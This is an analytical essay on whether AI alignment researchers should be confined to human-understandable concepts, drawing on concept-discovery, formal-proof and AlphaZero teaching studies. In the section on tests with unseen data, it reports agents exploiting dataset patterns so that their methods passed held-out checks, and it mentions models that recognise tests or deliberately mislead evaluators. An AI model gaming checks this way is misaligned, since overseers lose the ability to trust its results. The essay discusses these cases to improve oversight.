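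*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts with a few definitions and combines them by fixed rules. For example, from "x times z equals y" it can form "there is a z such that x times z equals y", which means that x divides y. The agent earns a point whenever it reaches an item on a list of known concepts, conjectures and theorems. A short program rates how interesting each concept is, and the agent develops those with high ratings. A language model writes and improves these rating programs. In one version, a language model also looks for useful pieces in the best programs every eight rounds and stores them for reuse, much as DreamCoder does.

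The table shows the average number of listed items the agent found in a 60-second run, from three sets of starting definitions.

| How the agent rates concepts | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | A finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Prefers simple constructions | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Evolved program, no stored pieces | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| Evolved program, stored pieces | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

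Starting from basic arithmetic, the agent found the concept of a prime number. But storing reusable pieces helped in only one of the three settings, and the gain was small compared with the variation between the four runs. In the other two settings, it sped up early progress but led to a lower final score. Tsoukalas and colleagues blame "lock-in": the language model kept reusing the stored pieces and stopped producing varied programs. So a system's own inventions can narrow its search too. A simple preference for concepts with few construction steps also beat every other hand-written rating. A mild preference for simplicity may hold an AAR back only slightly at first, although the evolved programs found far more once the agent had arithmetic to build on.

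Forming a new concept may depend as much on attempts at proof as on data. In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on Leonhard Euler's 1758 conjecture that every polyhedron satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 because it has a hole. Mathematicians needed a precise concept of a hole to repair the conjecture, which led to homology, a way of counting holes with algebra.

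In the experiment, one agent proposed formulas to fit data about spheres, doughnut shapes and other surfaces. A second agent shifted the first one's attention between examples, and the first earned its largest reward for conjectures that an automated prover could prove. In the setting closest to Euler's, the full system used the quantity V − E + F in 2.5% of its statements and the algebraic count of holes in 5.7%. Neither concept appeared in the 750 statements that formula-fitting alone produced. Without the reward for provability, the share of statements using the count of holes fell to 3.2%. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they presented the surfaces in a modern algebraic form, and that discovering this form was itself a breakthrough.

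Both of these systems rediscovered concepts that mathematicians already had, and Tsoukalas and colleagues' scoring would have given no credit for a useful concept missing from the list. Better evidence is hard to get. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. It describes finding the right definitions as at least as important as proving theorems, but has no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI systems can do it. Language models also seem to need guidance when inventing concepts. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) describes an agent that builds a library of concepts as it plays through different environments. Its designers gave it a few unrelated examples to imitate because, without any guidance, current language models have trouble choosing concepts that are neither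 too narrow nor too broad.

### Go without human games

The best-known evidence that human knowledge can limit a machine's performance comes from Go. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned from human games. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). It was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. After three days of training, it beat the 2016 version by 100 games to 0.

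The two programs also differed in design, so AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and some hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network only to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences and later played some of its own more often.

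The matches measure what a program loses by starting from human examples, as all language models do. They don't measure what it would lose by being confined to human concepts, because none of these programs was forbidden to form new ones. A Go program also gets a definite result from each game, a win or a loss, and AlphaGo Zero played almost five million games against itself in its first three days. Alignment would be more like Go if Leike's formal theory existed, because each proposed method would then have a definite result.

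### Whether alignment needs new concepts

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has long argued that alignment researchers lack basic understanding. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), he illustrated this with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a supposed chess-playing machine had to be a hoax, because no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited power could play perfectly by searching all possible moves. After Shannon, programmers still needed faster computers and better shortcuts, but they knew what they were trying to approximate. Soares thought alignment was still at the stage before Shannon, since nobody could describe a safe and highly capable system, even one with unlimited computing power. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment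 challenge* (2022), he added that most research plans don't address the danger that a system's abilities will extend to new situations much further than its good behaviour does.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, also thinks the field mainly lacks understanding. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argues that early AI researchers are likely to produce plausible but flawed solutions for aligning stronger systems, and that people will accept these because they can't tell them from sound ones.

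Researchers who favour empirical iteration would rather improve methods by testing them on current models. Leike described his own approach this way in 2022. It relied on a few general ideas, such as that evaluating work is easier than producing it, rather than on a formal theory. He called this unsatisfactory but thought it was making real progress. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers without any major conceptual advance that they can't test by checking its predictions. In a 2026 study, Wen and colleagues, including Leike, question whether research needs good taste. They suggest that if only results count, trying many different things may be enough. For example, an elegant method that estimates the probability that each label is correct might do worse than training a model on its own answers.

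The two sides disagree more about timing than about whether new concepts will ever be useful. Carlsmith's claim leaves room for concepts as new as those of relativity, as long as experiments can test them. Experimental scientists have often needed such concepts, as Black did when he distinguished heat from temperature. Leike expected that a permanent solution to alignment would require work very different from today's, and that people could do it only with a lot of automation. But he also described a route on which alignment research just stays ahead of each new generation of AI systems, and familiar ideas might be enough for that for some time. The first two premises of the capability argument are therefore plausible for a permanent solution but much less certain for the next few models.

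Neither Soares nor Wentworth concludes that AARs should be free to invent the missing concepts. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky reject the plan of having AI solve alignment, because people would already have to trust any AI capable of solving it. Wentworth doubts that people can delegate a problem when they don't understand it well enough to recognise good work. Both objections expose a gap in the capability argument, because even if all three of its premises are true, giving AARs more freedom helps only if people can tell a good new concept from a bad one.

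### What current AARs would lose

So far, little evidence suggests that AARs depend on unfamiliar concepts. In the April study, the score kept rising after the agents' ideas had stopped getting more complex. But Wen and colleagues measured complexity by lines of code, lines of pseudocode and a rating by Claude, none of which shows whether an idea is familiar.

DreamCoder's programs became shorter when it invented new functions, so an automated alignment researcher that invented useful concepts might also improve its score without writing more complicated code. The agents' reliance on familiar signals and published techniques is better evidence that they were not inventing concepts.

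The best of the five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail combines familiar techniques. It finds a pattern inside the strong model that separates true statements from false ones, and gives more weight to training examples on which this pattern agrees with the weak teacher. It then makes small random changes to the model and keeps the direction of those that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the two chatbot replies swap places. A confinement rule that excluded Overlap Density would still have permitted this better method. The rule might have hindered the research indirectly, since the agents shared their findings and one idea may have prompted another. To measure this effect, researchers would need to run confined and unconfined teams on the same problem, which nobody has yet reported doing.

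A lack of variety seems to have been a bigger obstacle, and the vague directions people chose helped to overcome it. In development runs, however, a long list of specific ideas Claude had written in advance made progress much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work. So human guidance can widen a search, as long as it leaves the details open.

Prescribed workflows hurt the agents' results. Wen and colleagues explain that a fixed sequence of steps pushed agents into full experiments before they had tested the assumptions behind them, while agents without the sequence ran quick, small tests first. Opponents of confinement might cite this finding, but a workflow limits what an agent does and in what order, whereas confinement limits the concepts it uses. An agent could follow either rule while breaking the other. The finding is still relevant to how confinement is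 enforced. If an AAR had to get its terms approved before every experiment, confinement would become a rigid workflow too. A developer could avoid this by checking the terms only in finished reports.

### Rivals that do not confine their AARs

A small loss of speed can still matter when developers compete. Leike's second route requires alignment research to keep pace with capabilities. He expected that slowing capabilities research enough would be prohibitively difficult, so the remaining option is to spend more computing power on automated alignment research. Suppose a new generation of AI systems arrives every 12 months and unconfined AARs need 10 months to work out how to make it safe. If confinement makes them 30% slower, they need 13 months. They then fall another month behind with each generation, when without confinement they would have finished early.

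Nobody knows how much would be lost by confining automated alignment researchers to concepts humans understand. The measured losses from legibility training do not include the loss from missing concepts. The loss also depends on where the rule applies. If a developer confined its alignment research but let other agents use any concept to make models more capable, it would slow down only the work that is supposed to keep those models safe.

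Competitors with unconfined AARs could also gain customers by finding better training methods, and a developer under that pressure might quietly relax its rule. It could recover some of the loss by adopting methods its rivals publish, but only if its staff could understand them well enough to use them in a safety assessment. An agreement among developers would reduce the pressure, though outsiders could verify compliance only for reports and official metrics.

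## Free search with results that humans can check

A developer that fears falling behind its rivals could stop regulating concepts and check results instead. Under this policy of free search, an AAR may use any concept while looking for an answer, as long as people can check the result in terms they understand. Leike described the same idea in his remark about not restricting the search to techniques humans could devise.

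The policy assumes that people can verify a result without understanding how it was found, which is often true. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to check the answer, even if the numbers came from a method nobody can follow.

Claims that something doesn't exist are harder to check. Confirming that 8,053 has no factors except 1 and itself takes 24 divisions by the obvious method, one for each prime up to 89. If an AAR reports that a certain prompt makes a chatbot reveal a customer's address, people can run the prompt and see, however strange the reasoning behind it, but they can't try every prompt to check a report that none will. Free search is therefore better suited to finding faults in a model than to showing that it has none, which is what a safety assessment needs.

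### Formal proof

Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean and have a computer check every step. A reader who trusts the checker has to understand the statement and its definitions, but not the proof, even if it runs to a thousand pages and uses concepts no person has. For example, if the theorem is that for every whole number there is a larger prime, the reader needs to check how the file defines "prime". If the definition mistakenly includes every odd number, Lean will accept an easy proof of a different theorem.

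OpenAI has provided the largest trial of this approach so far. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised Lean versions of many of the proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 families of results and that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated one argument and affected two related papers, and that OpenAI revised 14 others.

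In October, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure on 29 November, so more than half of the results seem to depend on human readers to check them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

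According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim found that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture simplified his own work. But the proof had not yet passed any check, and Kim doubted that anyone understood it. With a Lean proof, he could have relied on the theorem without understanding why it was true.

Even then, he could have relied only on the theorem. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, although the original expression equals 1. The chatbot replaced this with the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A careless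 user might have concluded that Lean had confirmed the faulty argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one step, the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The Lean version needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so its bound is weaker, and it uses a different argument to prove it. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

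This is acceptable under free search, because the policy requires only a verified theorem. But if an AAR submits a Lean proof with an English explanation, reviewers should not treat the explanation, or any intermediate result in it, as verified.

A correct proof can also support a misleading claim. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematics behind particle physics and features in a problem with a $1 million prize. A committee of physicists at first kept the 1,147-page proof private and released the Lean code before the document. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes the kind of existence the model proved, unless the proof also establishes further properties.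 If so, the announcement could be misleading even if all the Lean code is correct.

The blog is openly hostile to OpenAI, but it raises a question that no proof checker can answer, namely whether the formal statement means what people think it means. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, complains that the committee's assessments of the Yang–Mills material mainly check whether the Lean statements match the claims in English. People would have to do this same checking under free search.

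These results don't show that free search leads to alien concepts. 72news.ru also reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, and that researchers have since verified the proof. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures people had built.

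### Why most alignment claims have no formal statement

A few claims about AI systems are easy to state formally. Let f be an image classifier and x a picture. One can ask for a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every picture x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most 0.01.

Anyone can learn what this means, and researchers have proved statements like it for small networks. Now try the claim that a chatbot M is honest:

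for every conversation c and sentence s, if M asserts s in c, then M believes s.

This is less precise than it looks, because there is no agreed definition of "asserts" or "believes" in terms of a network's numbers. A definition of "asserts" would have to exclude irony and role-play. A researcher could define belief as a certain reading on a probe of the model's internal states, but the theorem would then be about the probe's readings.

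Carlsmith says people can evaluate work on formalising such concepts only by thinking about it. His examples include attempts to formalise agency and to define when someone can defend a model against backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). These are parts of the problem, but complete success on both would not define an aligned system.

Translation into formal language is difficult even in mathematics. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than predicting whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. Their result concerns the general case, and people often translate individual theorems well. Translation is probably harder in alignment, where key terms lack the agreed definitions that mathematical terms such as "prime number" have.

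### Tests on data the agents have not seen

Most alignment methods will therefore need an experimental check. The simplest is to test a method on data that the agents did not use in their search. After the April study, Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found using chat data and tested them on mathematics and coding problems. They allowed themselves to tune settings but not to change the methods.

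Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and that the code score was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, a method found by the agents improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

According to Anthropic's summary, the production trial used the most effective method. But according to Wen and colleagues' technical account, it used a method that had scored 0.78 on chat data, lower than at least one other method. This method estimates how often the weak teacher errs on each kind of example, combines those estimates with the strong model's own predictions to correct the labels, and trains on the corrected labels. If the technical account is right, the most effective method may not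 have been tried in production.

Researchers could discover that the methods failed in some settings without understanding how they worked, which is a point in favour of free search. But Wen and colleagues could also explain the failures. The second-best method relies heavily on the answers the strong model gives without training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. In production, the model's preferences between pairs of replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers had required it to choose with a single letter, and suspect that letting it reason first might have helped.

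These explanations let a developer predict that either method will work poorly wherever the strong model's first guesses are poor. If a method were alien, the developer would know only that it worked on mathematics and failed on code. The developer would have no basis for predicting whether it would work on legal questions, and would have to test each new field separately.

Tests on new data can also have the same flaw as the original data. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On code, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which groups of solutions were more often right. Wen and colleagues had prepared separate, harder problems to catch methods that worked only on the original data. Methods that exploited such patterns passed those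 tests too, presumably because the harder problems had the same patterns.

The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks and recognised them only because they could follow what the agents had done. Losing that safeguard is a serious weakness of free search. Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents search on several kinds of data, then testing the resulting methods on entirely new datasets. They also found that capping agents' submissions stopped the cheating only when the cap was very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

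Even a fair test can miss rare failures. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 3,000 test conversations without a failure, a developer can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. But a chatbot that has ten million conversations a day could still fail nearly 10,000 times a day.

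The calculation also assumes that future conversations will resemble the test conversations, so it doesn't apply if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, or if a situation arises that nobody thought to test. In those cases, knowing how a method works may be the only reason to expect it to keep working.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. They can evaluate number-go-up research by a metric, normal science by experiment and mathematics, and conceptual research only by thinking about it. To evaluate normal science, people ask whether an experiment was sound, how to interpret it and what the interpretation predicts. One of his examples of normal science is the finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in other ways. Conceptual research includes identifying new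 ways AI could become dangerous and planning an overall strategy.

The division depends on whether people can test an idea, not on how original it is, so even Einstein's theory of relativity falls outside conceptual research. An astronomer in 1919 who couldn't understand curved spacetime could still measure whether starlight bent near the sun by the predicted amount. Free search could work the same way for an AAR's strange theory, provided the theory makes predictions people can test.

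In normal science, however, reviewers have to decide what a result means and which experiment to run next, as well as check predictions, and they usually need to understand the concepts to make those decisions. So free search suits number-go-up research best, normal science less well, and conceptual research hardly at all.

When people can't judge a piece of work directly, Carlsmith suggests that they also consider the process that produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because Bob seems incapable of inventing such a detailed story, but a superintelligent Bob could easily invent one. Researchers would get this kind of evidence about AI systems by studying their behaviour. For example, they might train a model on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that they can still check, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on problems they can't. Carlsmith warns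 that this won't work if the model is deliberately misleading them.

His plan is to automate the checkable kinds of alignment research first. The resulting agents would then run many experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether AI assistance helps those people spot the mistakes.

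Such experiments are a sensible use of AARs, and free search would be fairly safe while researchers check the results mainly by experiment. Checking becomes harder when developers apply the findings to conceptual questions about alignment. Carlsmith concedes that experiments are harder to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, because the right answers are harder to obtain. He also doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone divided the job into small tasks and let AI systems debate the details. Expert reviewers might have similar trouble evaluating superhuman research.

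A developer could adapt the experiment with planted mistakes to test free search. The developer would give reviewers reports that rely on a concept they haven't learned, plant errors in some of the reports, and compare how many errors the reviewers catch with and without being taught the concept.

### Where free search breaks down

People can use proofs, tests or their own judgement to check an AAR's answer if the AAR used an unfamiliar concept only to find it. These checks stop working when the concept is part of the claim, the metric or the definition of success, because people then no longer know what they have checked. A developer that adopts free search therefore still has to limit all three to concepts humans understand.

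Suppose a developer asks an AAR to stop a customer-service chatbot from revealing private information. The AAR chooses 2,000 training examples by a property it calls R, which nobody manages to learn. To test the examples, staff set up 4,000 new conversations, each with an invented phone number in the customer's file. The original chatbot reveals the number in 600 of them, or 15%. The staff themselves then train a fresh copy of the original on the chosen examples, so that nothing else the AAR did can affect the outcome. This copy reveals the number in 40 conversations, or 1%.

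The claim is that the chatbot now leaks phone numbers in about 1% of such conversations. R isn't part of the claim, and the staff chose the test without using R, so they can accept the claim without knowing whether R is a deep discovery or a lucky accident. They can't assume that the chatbot will protect medical records equally well, but they can test that too.

Suppose the AAR instead offers a guarantee, which nobody can provide for a large language model today. It submits a Lean proof that the chatbot never reveals private information in a "closed" conversation. The definition of "closed" is 400 lines long and relies on R. Lean accepts the proof, but if no possible conversation meets that definition, the theorem is true of every chatbot, including one that gives customers' files to anyone who asks.

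The staff can rule out that possibility by applying the definition to the 600 conversations in which the original chatbot leaked a number. If 30 of them are closed, the definition is not empty, but the theorem covers only 5% of the known leaks. The staff could also let the chatbot answer only when a conversation is closed, though it might then refuse most customers. They still couldn't tell a reviewer what kinds of conversation the guarantee covers or whether it leaves out the most dangerous ones. Somebody would have to learn what "closed" means before the theorem could support a safety assessment.

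## Introducing new concepts in stages

People need time to learn what an AAR means by a term such as "closed", so under staged concept introduction, a developer admits new concepts a few at a time, each after humans have learned and tested it. An AAR may use any concept in its search, but its reports and official metrics may contain only admitted concepts. The developer therefore begins with confinement and loosens it as its staff learn new concepts.

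### A procedure in seven steps

Suppose an AAR wants to recommend deleting "type K" examples, which no person can yet recognise, from a chatbot's training data. The developer could handle the term as follows:

1. The AAR proposes the concept and states what people could do with it that they can't do now.
2. It defines the concept in familiar words and supplies 100 sorted examples, including some near misses.
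3. It makes predictions that could fail. For instance, it predicts that deleting 500 type-K examples will raise the chatbot's honesty score by at least three points, and that deleting 500 random ones will not. Staff run both experiments.
4. A tutor teaches the concept to several reviewers, for at most ten hours each.
5. The reviewers sort new cases on their own and take the other tests of legibility.
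6. If they pass, the developer allows the concept provisionally. Reports may use it for six months, but no claim in a safety assessment may rest on it alone, and staff keep a list of every report that uses it.
7. The developer withdraws the concept if a prediction fails on a later model or if reviewers begin to disagree about new cases. Staff then recheck every report on the list.

The predictions come before the teaching so that reviewers don't spend ten hours on a worthless concept.

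Nobody seems to have run this whole procedure. The order, the time limits and the rules for provisional use and withdrawal are reconstructed from how scientists usually treat new ideas. Researchers have tried some of the other steps separately. They have found concepts inside a chess program, taught them to people and tested those people on new cases. They have also asked a language model to define a new word and checked whether the definition works.

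### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from the chess program AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts absent from human games and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

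AlphaZero chooses moves using a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program, which plays out many continuations and picks the best line. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's internal numbers at each position along the line AlphaZero preferred and along lines it rejected. They then looked for candidate concepts, each a set of weights that gives the preferred line a higher score at every step while relying on as few of the numbers as possible. For plans that avoid something, the preferred line gets the lower score.

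Suppose the network had only three internal numbers, and they were (4, 2, 7) on the preferred line and (1, 2, 9) on a rejected one. A weight of 1 on the first number gives the preferred line the higher score, 4 to 1. So does a weight of −1 on the third number, −7 to −9. If a second comparison has (3, 5, 8) on the preferred line and (2, 1, 6) on the rejected one, the weight on the first number still works, but the weight on the third fails because −8 is lower than −6. With enough comparisons, few candidate weightings remain.

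The real layers have 16,384 numbers each. Schut and colleagues picked two layers in which AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than grandmasters' games, 8,269 against 7,857 in one layer and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack, although a direction in a network isn't necessarily a useful idea. To avoid elementary concepts, they also used positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, which means the stronger one would score about 61% against the other.

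To find out which candidates were teachable, they used a machine student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the positions that exemplify the concept. They trained it to copy the final version's moves on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This student improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

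To judge novelty, they tried to rebuild each remaining candidate from patterns in human games, and then from the same number of patterns in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error with human patterns − error with AlphaZero's patterns

The researchers kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error no matter how many patterns they allowed, which removed another 27.1%. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would remain. Lisa Schut, a former professional chess player, also checked the remaining candidates by hand and removed silly ones.

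Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first looked for the best continuation without help. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but with no explanation and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

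| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, but the scores imply 9. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, showed no change on three and did worse on two.

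The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero, but that standard error looks too small. The 13 concepts produced eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.32, and the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The gain is probably real, but much less certain than it would be with the reported standard error.

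It is also unclear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and describe no control group. They acknowledge that the lessons may only have prompted the players to look for strange moves, though they think this less likely with experts who look for such moves anyway. In their experiment with machine students, those trained on one concept's positions also got better at random positions, so a grandmaster might have learned something about AlphaZero's style in general. A control group could settle this by studying random AlphaZero positions and then taking the same test.

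In one puzzle that illustrates these concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn and then retreated it to that same square. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and still have the better position. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

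However, nobody can say exactly what the concept is. Schut and colleagues describe it roughly as using tactical threats to reach long-term goals, and concede that it may not be clear what their two printed examples have in common. On the tests of legibility, the players showed some ability to apply the concepts to new cases, but 24 correct answers out of 51 is well below any reasonable pass mark. The study did not test whether they could notice when a concept was misused or teach it to a colleague.

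More teaching might have helped. In a talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023), one of the researchers who ran the study, says that coaches of players this strong spend weeks, months or sometimes years teaching them one new thing. Kim adds that there were some concepts that none of the experts learned. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why those moves fail.

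In science, researchers have made more progress defining new concepts than teaching them. *InterPLM* (Elana Simon and James Zou, 2025) found many features inside a protein sequence model that match known biological concepts, such as binding sites, and others that seem coherent but match no existing label. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers checked whether it could use the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to new proteins. This resembles a test on new cases, but the language model made the predictions, so it doesn't show whether biologists could learn the unnamed features.

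### Training a new word

Examples can teach a concept that has no name, but people will need a word for it when they write reports. When Hewitt and colleagues argued for new words, they also sketched neologism learning, a way to give a language model a new word. A researcher adds the word to the model's vocabulary and uses it in ordinary prompts, such as "Give me a ___ answer". Training then adjusts the word's embedding until the model's answers resemble a set of examples. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

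A later study by Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, using 2,100 training examples for each of seven simple concepts. The researchers then asked the model 12 questions about what each new word meant, and a second, stronger model summarised the answers as a written description. To check a description, they replaced the word with it in the prompt and measured whether the model behaved the same way, a test they call plug-in evaluation.

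The table shows how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples each version closed. The last column gives the best result from a single-word synonym the model suggested.

| Concept | New word | Written description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
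| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well except for long answers, and the descriptions often worked about as well as the words. In the row for "like", however, the model could follow the new word perfectly, but its description captured only a third of the effect. An AAR might likewise use a concept reliably but define it badly.

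The row for wrong answers is more worrying. The training examples were incorrect answers, but the description is an instruction to reply with random words or characters and avoid coherent explanations. Gibberish is also incorrect, so the description scored 127%. A person who learned the concept from this description would look for nonsense and might miss a wrong answer that is fluent and confident. Plug-in evaluation measures whether a description has the intended effect on a score, and a description of a different concept can have that effect too.

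Another problem is that some synonyms work only for machines, as Hewitt and colleagues found. When they trained a word for single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini, a separate Google model, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to four. A developer that tested an AAR's definitions only on other models could therefore approve a word like "lack", so people also need to sort new cases using the definition.

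People already had all seven of these concepts. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a machine's own concept when they taught Gemma a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to its usual ones. A person could hardly judge this property by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with only five examples in its prompt. When asked for answers that were also short and contained more numbers, it scored 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples, on a scale where 1 means full success on all three. A model can therefore learn a word for a concept that people can't easily apply, and combine it with others. The study did not test whether people could then learn the concept from the model.

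### Compressing a body of research

Reviewers could also save time by learning concepts from a few well-chosen papers. Bowkis and colleagues propose "compactification", in which an agent would periodically write a few new research outputs that capture the findings of a large body of work. A second agent would then read only these outputs and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would give the outputs a higher score, and the developer could train the first agent to raise this score.

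Suppose AARs have written 1,000 papers, and the second agent can guess the outcomes of 50% of their experiments without reading anything. If reading five new papers raises this to 85%, those five contain most of what an agent needs to predict those outcomes. Reviewers should probably study a concept that appears in all five before one that helps explain a single result. Bowkis and colleagues also expect compactification to reduce the problem of correlated evidence, since a safety assessment would rely on fewer research outputs.

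They list this as an idea for future research and report no trial of it. The method has two weaknesses. Because another agent does the predicting, the five papers could be full of terms like "lack" that help machines but not people. A developer could guard against this by having human readers make some of the predictions. A compactification also scores higher for agreeing with the original papers, even where they are wrong. If 300 of the 1,000 papers share a false assumption, a good compactification will reproduce it. Reviewers might find the assumption more easily in five papers than in 300, but only if the agent has stated it. The developer should therefore also run experiments that the original papers did not cover.

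### How many concepts reviewers can handle

Reviewers could quickly fall behind. In an invented example, AARs propose 40 concepts a month, each concept takes 20 reviewer-hours to teach and test, and the reviewers have 400 hours a month in total. They can handle 20 concepts a month, so the backlog grows by 20 a month and reaches 240 after a year. A concept proposed then would wait 12 months for review.

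The delay gets worse when concepts build on one another. If reviewers take proposals in order, a concept that arrives in month *t* has 20*t* others ahead of it and waits *t* months, so the reviewers reach it in month 2*t*. Suppose an AAR can propose each new concept only after people have admitted the one it builds on. If it proposes the first in month 1, the reviewers reach it in month 2, the next in month 4, and the following three in months 8, 16 and 32. An idea that depends on all five would take almost three years.

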